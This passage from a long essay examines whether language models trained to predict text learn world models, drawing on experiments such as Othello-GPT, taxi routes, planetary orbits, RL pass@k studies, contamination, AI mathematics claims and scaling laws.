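Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted Yudkowsky's claim that the task has no ceiling at human level, but replied that we can infer very little from this about what a model will learn. Some people would love to predict lottery numbers, and we can't infer anything about their abilities from that. Kulveit thinks that a predictor with limited computing power will use it where it reduces the loss most. Modeling a person in enough detail to predict their random slips, for example, would be wasteful.

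The prime numbers illustrate his point. To a network that can't find the factors, their digits are effectively random, so it does best by assigning equal probability to all ten digits, for a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit. Getting slightly better at arithmetic doesn't help it factor a product of several hundred digits, so it can't learn to do so through gradual improvement in training.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, formerly of OpenAI, compared the situation to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but written in a secret code. Perfect play requires breaking the code. A player who wins a third of the time has obviously not broken it, however hard perfect play may be. In the same way, the difficulty of predicting text perfectly is little evidence about a model whose predictions are far from perfect.

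Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by predicting it. Suppose the model has to forecast how a news story will end. It could predict the outcome directly from what it has learned about such events, or it could write out a thoughtful person's reasoning step by step and reach a forecast that way. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability must come from copying useful steps that people have already worked out. The copied steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people use them.

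This would help the critics less than it might seem. A model that has learned by copying to split 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 can do the same with other numbers, and so can pass the application test without a deeper model of the writer. The latent-thought experiments fit Christiano's account, because small models improved a great deal when their training text included the reasoning behind it. Copying seems less promising for discovery, where nobody has written the steps down yet. Christiano expects a near-perfect predictor to have almost no need to copy, but he also expects AI to transform the world well before anyone builds such a predictor.

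A model of people and their world may also not be the simplest explanation of the data. A table of which words follow which is far simpler. For someone who walks around a rock and sees it from every side, the rock is the obvious explanation for what they see. A network that receives trillions of tokens starts with no information about people, and their existence is not an obvious explanation for a string of symbols.

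Simplicity has to be weighed against accuracy, however, and accuracy counts for more as the data grow. Suppose that modelling people adds a billion bits to the program and saves 0.01 bits per token. Over ten billion tokens it saves only 100 million bits, so the simpler program gives the shorter total description. Over a trillion tokens it saves ten billion bits, ten times what it added to the program. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds the better explanation, and the cleanest ones use small worlds whose rules the researchers know exactly.

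### Othello from lists of moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal requires knowing the current colour of each disc, which may change many times in a game.

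Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games written as lists of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. The lists contained no board, no colours and no rules. A program had picked each move at random from the legal ones, so knowing strategy didn't help predict it. The best possible predictor would give every legal move the same probability. For example, four moves are legal at the start of a game, so the lowest average loss a predictor can achieve on the first move is 2 bits.

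After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

They then used a probe to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict a variable from the network's internal values. Here, it predicted whether each square was empty, black or white at a given point in a game. It got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network with random weights got 26.2% wrong.

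A successful probe shows that the network contains the information but not that the network uses it. If a network stores two numbers, a and b, but outputs only a, a probe could still read b perfectly, although b has no effect on the output. It could also read a + b, although the network never adds them. Vafa and colleagues point out more generally that when a probe can read many variables from the same network, probing can't show which ones the network uses. The probe may also do some of the computation itself, since a sufficiently powerful one could reconstruct the board from a stored list of moves.

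Changing a variable can settle whether the network uses it. In the imaginary network, changing a alters the output and changing b does not. Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test on the Othello network. They picked a disc, adjusted the network's internal values until the probe reported a different state for that square, and let the network continue. If it was using the board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. Before the adjustment, its predictions had an average of 2.68 errors per position when checked against the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Afterward, the average was 0.12. The method worked equally well for arrangements of discs that no real game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling positions from its training.

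Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, which left some suspicion that the probe was working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of that suspicion by showing that a much simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums of the network's values, can read the board if it classifies each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of by colour. The network has to predict moves for both players in turn, so whose disc it is matters more for the prediction than whether it is black or white.

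In 2024 Adam Karvonen got similar results with a network trained on real chess games, one character at a time. A simple probe correctly identified the contents of about 99% of squares, and editing the network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. The network had also learned to estimate how strong the players were. When Karvonen adjusted the values that represented skill, the network won up to 2.6 times as many games. Skill is a property of the people who produced the moves and is not part of the rules of chess, so this is a small but direct example of what Sutskever described.

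Later work showed that a network can represent the board accurately without learning the rules in the compact form a person would use. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reported that many of Othello-GPT's units apply narrow rules. One might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then certain discs in that row now belong to the other player. A person would state one rule for all rows, columns and diagonals, but the network seems to have learned many special cases that together give almost the same answers.

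### Programs and scattered facts

Bender and Koller argued that a model could not learn to execute Java from code alone. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested a milder version of this claim in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), a revision of work first published in 2023. They generated about a million short programs for an imaginary robot on a grid, with commands such as "move", "turn right" and "put down a marker". They then trained a transformer to predict texts token by token. Each text gave several examples of the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program.

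By the end of training, Jin and Rinard's network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given only before-and-after examples of the grid. The training texts never showed the grid partway through a program, but a probe could still read from the network where the robot was and which way it was facing after each command. These readings became more accurate as the network's programs improved.

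To find out whether the probe was doing the interpreting, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. A robot that faces north and turns right should end up facing east, but under an altered meaning it might face west. If the network stored only the list of commands and the probe interpreted them, a new probe should learn the altered meanings just as easily. The new probe did significantly worse, so the network itself must have done some of the interpreting, using the true meanings.

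This is good evidence that the network computed the robot's position, but weaker evidence that it used the position to choose commands, because the researchers changed the probe's task but not the network's representation of the robot's position. Unlike in Bender and Koller's experiment, every text included inputs and outputs. The result therefore supports the idea that unit tests in ordinary code could teach a model what the code does, but it doesn't show that a model could learn this without such examples.

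A fact may also be missing from every document and yet follow from many of them together. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between an unnamed place, "City 50337", and known cities. One distance puts the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. A second leaves at most two candidates, and a third usually decides between them. The trained model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what country it is in, without writing out any reasoning or being given the distances again.

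The team got similar results with other hidden facts. After training on the results of individual coin flips, a model could sometimes identify whether a coin was biased, and after training on pairs of inputs and outputs, it could write down the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, especially in the weaker model and for more complicated structures. Both models had already learned a great deal about Paris and functions in earlier training, and OpenAI had post-trained them. The experiments therefore show that a model can identify which familiar thing explains new data, but not that it can form a new concept.

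*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that in many such cases, the extra training amounted to adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values, which pushed it towards a general concept it already had. Adding such numbers directly, without training the network in the usual way, had the same effect. On this account, small adjustments during training pushed the model towards "Paris" because that reduced the errors on all the distances at once, and the model need not have done anything like drawing circles on a map.

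### Taxi routes in New York

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a much less favourable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks seemed to have learned the map by the standards of the early Othello work, since they almost always proposed legal turns and a probe could identify the current intersection about 90% of the time.

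The researchers then compared the networks' predictions for pairs of taxis that had reached the same corner by different streets and had the same destination. Both taxis can continue in exactly the same ways, so a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations for both, but these networks often did not. The map that the team reconstructed from the predictions contained streets that do not exist, some of which ran at impossible angles or passed over other streets.

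The mistakes hardly mattered on ordinary journeys but became serious when the researchers forced the networks to make occasional detours. With a detour at only about one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest paths fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A driver with an accurate map would have found another way. A network trained on random routes did much better, although its map was still imperfect. That network was also larger and had more training data, so the random routes may not be the only reason it did better.

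### Testing what a network carries over to new tasks

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues developed a test of whether a network applies its world model to something new. In the simplest version, they give each state of the world, such as each possible Othello board, a random label of 0 or 1. They train the network a little further on a few labelled examples, ask it to label others, and repeat the process with fresh labels. Two numbers summarise the results:

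- respecting state = the probability of the same answer, given the same state;
- distinguishing state = 1 − the probability of the same answer, given different states.

A network that always answered 0 would get a perfect score of 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so both measures are needed. The team calls this test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some conclusions over others when the data allow several. Unlike an ordinary probe, the test doesn't look inside the network.

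Networks trained on Othello did poorly on this test. They often treated two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because a network may work out the whole board to find the legal moves, and a small amount of further training may then draw mostly on the legal moves, which are closer to its output. But a network that represents the board may not be able to use it for other tasks. Networks that did better on this test were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board.

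### Planetary orbits and the reply of 2026

The network that predicted planetary positions very accurately but gave nonsensical forces also did badly on the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned a patchwork of rules for particular tasks. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues looked inside the network Vafa's team had released and found a more basic problem: it did not have a good map of space.

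The network had to learn from its data which of the 7,000 bins, or tokens, on each axis were neighbours. An orbit the size of the Earth's spans about 140 bins. After the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, the best weighted sum of its internal values for a token gave that token's position with an R² of about 0.86. In the resulting map, points on a circle appeared as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, and a distance that is 10% too large makes the force about 17% too weak, so a network with such an inaccurate map has little chance of finding the law. Liu and colleagues concede that the network could have held a better map in a more complicated form that their method missed.

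To find out when a good map does appear, they trained small networks on a point that swings back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. Giving each token more than about eight internal values hardly helped. With the full 7,000 bins, improvement slowed markedly as the data increased towards 100 million tokens, whereas reducing the number of bins to 128 helped greatly. In this case, choosing a better input helped more than using a larger network or more data.

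A network given continuous coordinates doesn't have to learn the map, but Vafa's team had found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suspect that bins helped by rounding each prediction to an allowed value, which keeps errors small. When Liu's team added noise during training, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every amount of data they tested.

The reason a short window of past positions favours Newton is easiest to see in the equation that a simulation might use to find a planet's next position from the last two:

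next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the Sun. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the Sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and a time step of 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' data. If the planet is now at x = 1, it was at x = 0.980 one step ago. A straight line would take it to x = 1.020. Gravity subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives 0.980, correct to three decimal places. A network that is given only two positions can't make this correction well unless it calculates something equivalent to the force.

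A network that sees more of the past has another option. An ellipse with the Sun at one focus satisfies

r = p − ax − by,

where r is the distance from the Sun, x and y are the planet's coordinates, and p, a and b are three numbers that fix the shape and direction of the orbit. Three past positions are enough to find them. The network can then continue the curve, as Kepler would have, without calculating a force.

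None of Liu and colleagues' changes told the network that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. But the researchers chose the short window knowing that Newton's law depends only on the recent past, and a scientist who did not know the law would have to discover that a short window was a good choice. Their simulated planets also moved one at a time around a sun of fixed mass, so the network could learn from these data how gravity changes with distance, but not how it depends on mass, which is also part of Newton's law.

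### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest successes come from data in which no shortcut predicts as well as tracking the hidden state. In random Othello games, the only thing to predict is which moves are legal. Expert players and taxi drivers have habits, and a network can predict much of what they do from those habits alone. When Vafa's team applied their 2024 tests to Othello, a network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. The set of random games was also more than a hundred times larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to quantity. For orbits, an ellipse is an especially good shortcut because it fits the training data about as well as Newton's law does.

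The experiments also tested different things. Li, Karvonen, and Jin and Rinard tested networks on the task the networks were trained for, where a partial or untidy world model may be good enough. The detours and the force predictions tested networks outside that task, much as the transfer test does, and there the gaps in their world models hurt their performance. Treutlein's models did transfer what they had learned, but they had first been trained on a large part of the internet and already had the concept they needed.

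If these differences are what matter, text about an exact science resembles the favourable cases in one way, because a single law can help to predict many kinds of passage. The inverse square law helps with passages about tides, satellites, comets and the weight of an astronaut on the Moon, while the rule that planets follow ellipses helps with only some of them. A network trained on all of these should therefore be more likely to learn the general law than one trained only on orbits. If a law appears in only one kind of problem, a network may learn just a shortcut for that problem.

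## Mathematics, programming and science as test cases

The researchers who trained networks on Othello or planetary orbits knew exactly what those networks had learned from. The leading AI systems of 2026 are far more capable, but they have also learned from images and from answers checked for correctness, and they can use tools, so their results alone do not show what a model can learn from raw text. A fairer test uses the base model, which is the model before post-training.

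### Base models over many attempts

Much of today's post-training is reinforcement learning with checked answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this teaches a model new reasoning or only makes it more reliable at using the reasoning it already has.

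They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model takes a test with two problems, solving the first on 30% of its attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 80% of its attempts but never solves the second. On a single attempt at each problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 40%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve the first at least once and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

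Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models on six mathematics tests. On a set of university-level problems, a trained model with 32 billion parameters did better than its base model when given few attempts, but was about 9 points behind when given 128. In one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the solutions to the hardest problems. These included 25 school word problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one of its solutions used correct reasoning.

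This result is discouraging for reinforcement learning, but it is a bigger problem for critics of text prediction. If the model could already produce the correct solutions before post-training, the raters and answer checkers cannot have taught it those solutions.

Two details weaken the point. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts needs someone else to pick out the right solution, so it passes the application test only weakly. Also, most of these base models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining data included mathematics written by earlier models that Alibaba had post-trained. The new models may therefore have learned from ordinary text some of what the earlier models learned from checked answers.

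Several later studies support Yue and colleagues. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models lose more solvable questions than they gain. In a single run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines twenty released models trained from models that could already reason at length. Newly solvable problems added a net of at most 2.1 points to any score. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang checked further. Where a length limit often cut answers short, most of the change came from whether a model finished within the limit, and the starting models closed much of that gap when Yang gave them more tokens.

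Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced a model's gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of its tokens. The training had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. The base model could evidently write most of a solution but chose badly at a few points. Those choices may be the hardest part of the problem, though, so they could account for much more than 4% of the skill.

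Other experiments have trained models to solve problems that they could not solve at the start. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen. A small post-trained Qwen model failed every puzzle in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Because it produced no complete solutions, rewarding only those taught it nothing. The team therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

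The reason for the initial failure lies in how the usual method scores an attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group.

The method makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by adding a stronger model's worked solutions to a few problems that the model being trained could barely solve or could not solve at all. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts then rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5 points. Part of this gain presumably came from the stronger model.

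Two further studies found wider gains without such a teacher during reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results on school word problems, whether it had 1 attempt or 32. When the researchers first trained the same model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching documents. After three rounds of training, it did better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen.

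The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. This fits most of these results. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and if a model already succeeds fairly often, it may do little more than make those successes more frequent. Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence about the training they examined, but it doesn't establish a general limit. Companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell how much of a commercial system's mathematical ability comes from text and how much from rewards.

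### Leaked test questions

Test questions and their answers often end up on the web, and from there in the training data. A question meant to test application then tests only recall. Pass@k is especially vulnerable, because a model that has only weakly memorized an answer may still produce it once in 128 attempts. Two of the tests that Yue and colleagues used, the MATH collection and the 2024 AIME, were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Reading the model's solutions would not reveal a leak, because published solutions include the reasoning, and the model could have memorized that too.

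Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their reinforcement-learning data, but could not remove them from Qwen's pretraining data. Yang added 276 recent contest problems, some of which appeared after the release of every model in the study. The invented programming language gives stronger protection against contamination, because neither it nor the puzzles existed when Alibaba trained the model.

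Claims of discovery face a similar problem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, 2025), which was useful as a literature search but wasn't new mathematics.

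### Mathematics

In a formal proof, every line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. The text contains everything needed to judge whether the proof is valid, and programs such as Lean can check it without any information about what the symbols refer to. The critics' second premise is therefore weak when applied to formal proofs. It applies better to the search for a proof, most of which mathematicians don't write down.

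The best early evidence about application comes from Minerva, which Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They took PaLM, a model trained to predict text, and continued that training on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva had no calculator, and its training used no human ratings or rewards for correct answers. With four worked examples in the prompt, it solved 33.6% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, against 8.8% for PaLM. Its score rose to 50.3% when it answered each problem many times and the team graded only the most common answer. The team also changed the wording or numbers of some problems. Minerva did not do clearly better on the originals, which suggests that it was not just recalling them.

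These problems require an exact answer, so guessing would score close to zero. Unless leaked questions explain most of Minerva's result, it refutes the strong version of the critics' claim for application in school mathematics. Base models have since improved a good deal. Zhang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, less than a hundredth the size of the largest Minerva, that solved 71.1% of a 500-problem selection from MATH in single attempts. The Qwen model's score is weaker evidence than Minerva's because its pretraining text probably included more leaked questions and more machine-written solutions.

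Finished systems have moved on to much harder problems. The research organisation Epoch AI assembled FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions with answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 questions, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The people who wrote the questions already knew the answers, so the benchmark is a very demanding test of applying mathematics rather than making discoveries. OpenAI had commissioned much of FrontierMath and could see many of its questions.

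Discovery requires problems that nobody has solved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean version does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models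 may have found two.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were close to a solution themselves, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the result would be weaker evidence of discovery, though producing a complete proof would still require more than recall.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and released the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). Less than a day later it withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s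 AI solving problems* (2026) reports that one of the three contained a single sign error, that the other two depended on that paper, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts.

About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Anyone can rerun those proofs, so checking them doesn't require trusting OpenAI. But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, and a mathematician still has to confirm that these match the problem. People have yet to check most of the other results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors that may be serious. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) said that OpenAI's advisory group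 of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space a needle needs to turn round. It claimed as well to have disproved a widely held assumption about the speed of algorithms, and released the model's output for both claims. A third claim was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page manuscript for this claim private while they checked it.

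They released the Lean code and then the manuscript in November. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. Roughly, the proof shows that a series of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties the theory needs, and under the rules of the million-dollar prize, such a result alone does not qualify. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the physicists' published checks mainly compare the Lean code with the claims made in words. Both posts are by a hostile critic, but the prize rules are public and the objection does not depend on any error in the proof.

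Even allowing for many mistakes, these results make it hard to argue that AI systems cannot discover mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about learning from text alone, because OpenAI has neither released the prompts nor described how it trained the model. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent, but Sutherland thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

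### Programming

Source code is not a description of a program in the way that a weather report is a description of a storm. The code is the program, and a computer can run it as written. It seldom records what happens during a run, though. Take three lines of Python:

```
total = 0
for x in [4, 7, 9]:
    total = total + x
```

When this code runs, total is 0, then 4, then 11 and finally 20. The values 11 and 20 don't appear in the code but follow from it and the rules of Python, so the difficulty, as with theorems, is in calculating them.

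Training to predict code was enough to teach an early model to write working programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) further trained a GPT model to predict public code from GitHub. They tested the resulting model, Codex, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems written by hand so that the answers would not be online. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and about 70% within 100 attempts, while GPT-3 solved none. A program that passes its tests does what the problem asks in at least the tested cases, so Codex had real but modest success at applying what it had learned.

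Running code in one's head is a different skill, and the one Bender and Koller thought a model could not learn from code. Gu and colleagues (2024) asked models for the output of short Python functions in *CRUXEval*. Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter model trained to predict code and other text, was right 46% of the time. Some of its training code presumably included unit tests, but the result shows that a model can learn part of the skill from ordinary collections of text and code.

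Meta tried to supply the rest by training a model on records of what happens when code runs. *CWM* (2025), by its FAIR CodeGen team, presents the model, called Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. The team trained it on these records after ordinary pretraining. Some came from a Python interpreter, and others from agents working step by step on software inside isolated copies of a computer system. For the three lines above, such a record would include the value of total after each line. The team then used reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, so we can't tell from the finished model's ability what the records contributed.

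The evidence for their value comes from ablations, experiments that leave out one ingredient of the training and measure the effect. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, reports that both kinds of record improved performance on later tasks. Code World Model learned from the records by predicting their tokens, so the survey's conclusion that a model for software engineering must do more than predict the next token doesn't follow. A computer can generate such records from public code, so this omission is one of the easier ones to repair.

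Sun and colleagues tested transfer with programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a box. After reinforcement learning on rotating balls and rotating boxes separately, a model did fairly well when both rotated at once. It remained weak on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as starting positions from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, which include no computer programs. To test whether it could program, they gave talkie and smaller models of the same type some Python functions as examples and then 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the modern web, although the larger models did slightly better than the smaller ones. Every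 correct program was a single line or a small change to an example.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions, but it could also have been luck, since the change is a single character and the model had 100 attempts. Either way, learning programming from a handful of examples is much harder than learning from millions of programs.

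### Science

Scientific papers leave out more than proofs or programs do. A typical paper gives the result, a summary of the method and a few graphs. It often omits the raw measurements and hardly ever includes the experiments that failed. The second premise is therefore strongest for science, especially for discovery.

Applying physics already seems harder for models than applying mathematics. Yang's five main starting models got 85% to 91% of their finished solutions right on the 500-problem MATH selection, but only 21% to 56% on physics. These models had all been post-trained, and the physics problems may simply be harder. Yang's explanation is that a physics problem begins with deciding which principle applies and which effects to ignore, and careful algebra can't correct a mistake made at that stage. Further reinforcement learning, almost entirely on mathematics, still made the models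 somewhat more reliable at physics. The average gain was about 3 points across the sixteen models that had enough room to finish their answers. This is a small sign of transfer, although some of the gain may come from better algebra.

To test fairly whether a model can make a discovery, researchers need one that has not read about it. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1910 does not reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), because later knowledge still affects its answers. Several groups have therefore trained models only on old text. Talkie is one of the largest. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another, with 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens of training text.

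Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Much of the evidence was in print by then, and astronomers had known for decades, for example, that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. Levine and colleagues propose tests of this kind, using later inventions such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but report no results.

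They did measure how well talkie anticipates history, using its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times. The loss was higher for events after 1930 than for earlier ones. It rose especially sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. This confirms that the model has learned less about the world after 1930, but gives little evidence about whether it could work out a scientific idea.

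Old text also causes practical problems. Software has to transcribe it from scanned pages, and in one experiment uncorrected errors cut a model's learning efficiency to 30% of what accurate transcriptions gave. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Modern facts also get into the training data through wrongly dated documents and later introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A model that had learned relativity this way might appear to discover it when it was only reproducing its training data.

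GPT-1900 comes closer to an actual test. Its developer, Michael Hla, trained the model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then on additional physics texts. The page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and has to reason about what is wrong. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, but because of the extra training, the score doesn't measure what the model learned from the old text alone. The exercise also leaves out a large part of discovery, because someone who knows the later physics has already chosen the observations that matter.

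Another way to avoid known answers is to use unpublished research. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), where agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, which is a substantial achievement, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the results may reflect a difference between mathematics and open-ended research. A proof is right or wrong, whereas in open-ended research someone has to judge whether an experiment answers the question, and published papers seldom record how their authors made such judgements.

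A natural remedy for the many gaps in papers is to train on the measurements themselves. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined. GraphCast, also from DeepMind, learned from 39 years of global weather records and beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers used. No amount of prose about proteins or storms would likely have taught either skill, because nobody has put the relevant patterns into words.

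A network trained on measurements can predict them well without finding the law behind them, as the first planetary-orbit experiment showed. GraphCast can forecast a storm but cannot explain one or suggest what to measure next. A physics textbook names the variables and states the law, but contains little of the data. Each source partly supplies what the other lacks, which is a good practical reason to train on both, whether or not text alone would eventually have been enough.

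## Can scaling close the gap?

The critics' fourth premise is that no feasible amount of data or computing power would make a text predictor good enough. Researchers can forecast quite accurately how a model's loss will fall as they enlarge it and train it on more text. Forecasting what the model will be able to do at a given loss is much harder, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### What the scaling law predicts

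The best-known forecast comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text, and estimates the irreducible entropy. The term A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. The other letters are constants.

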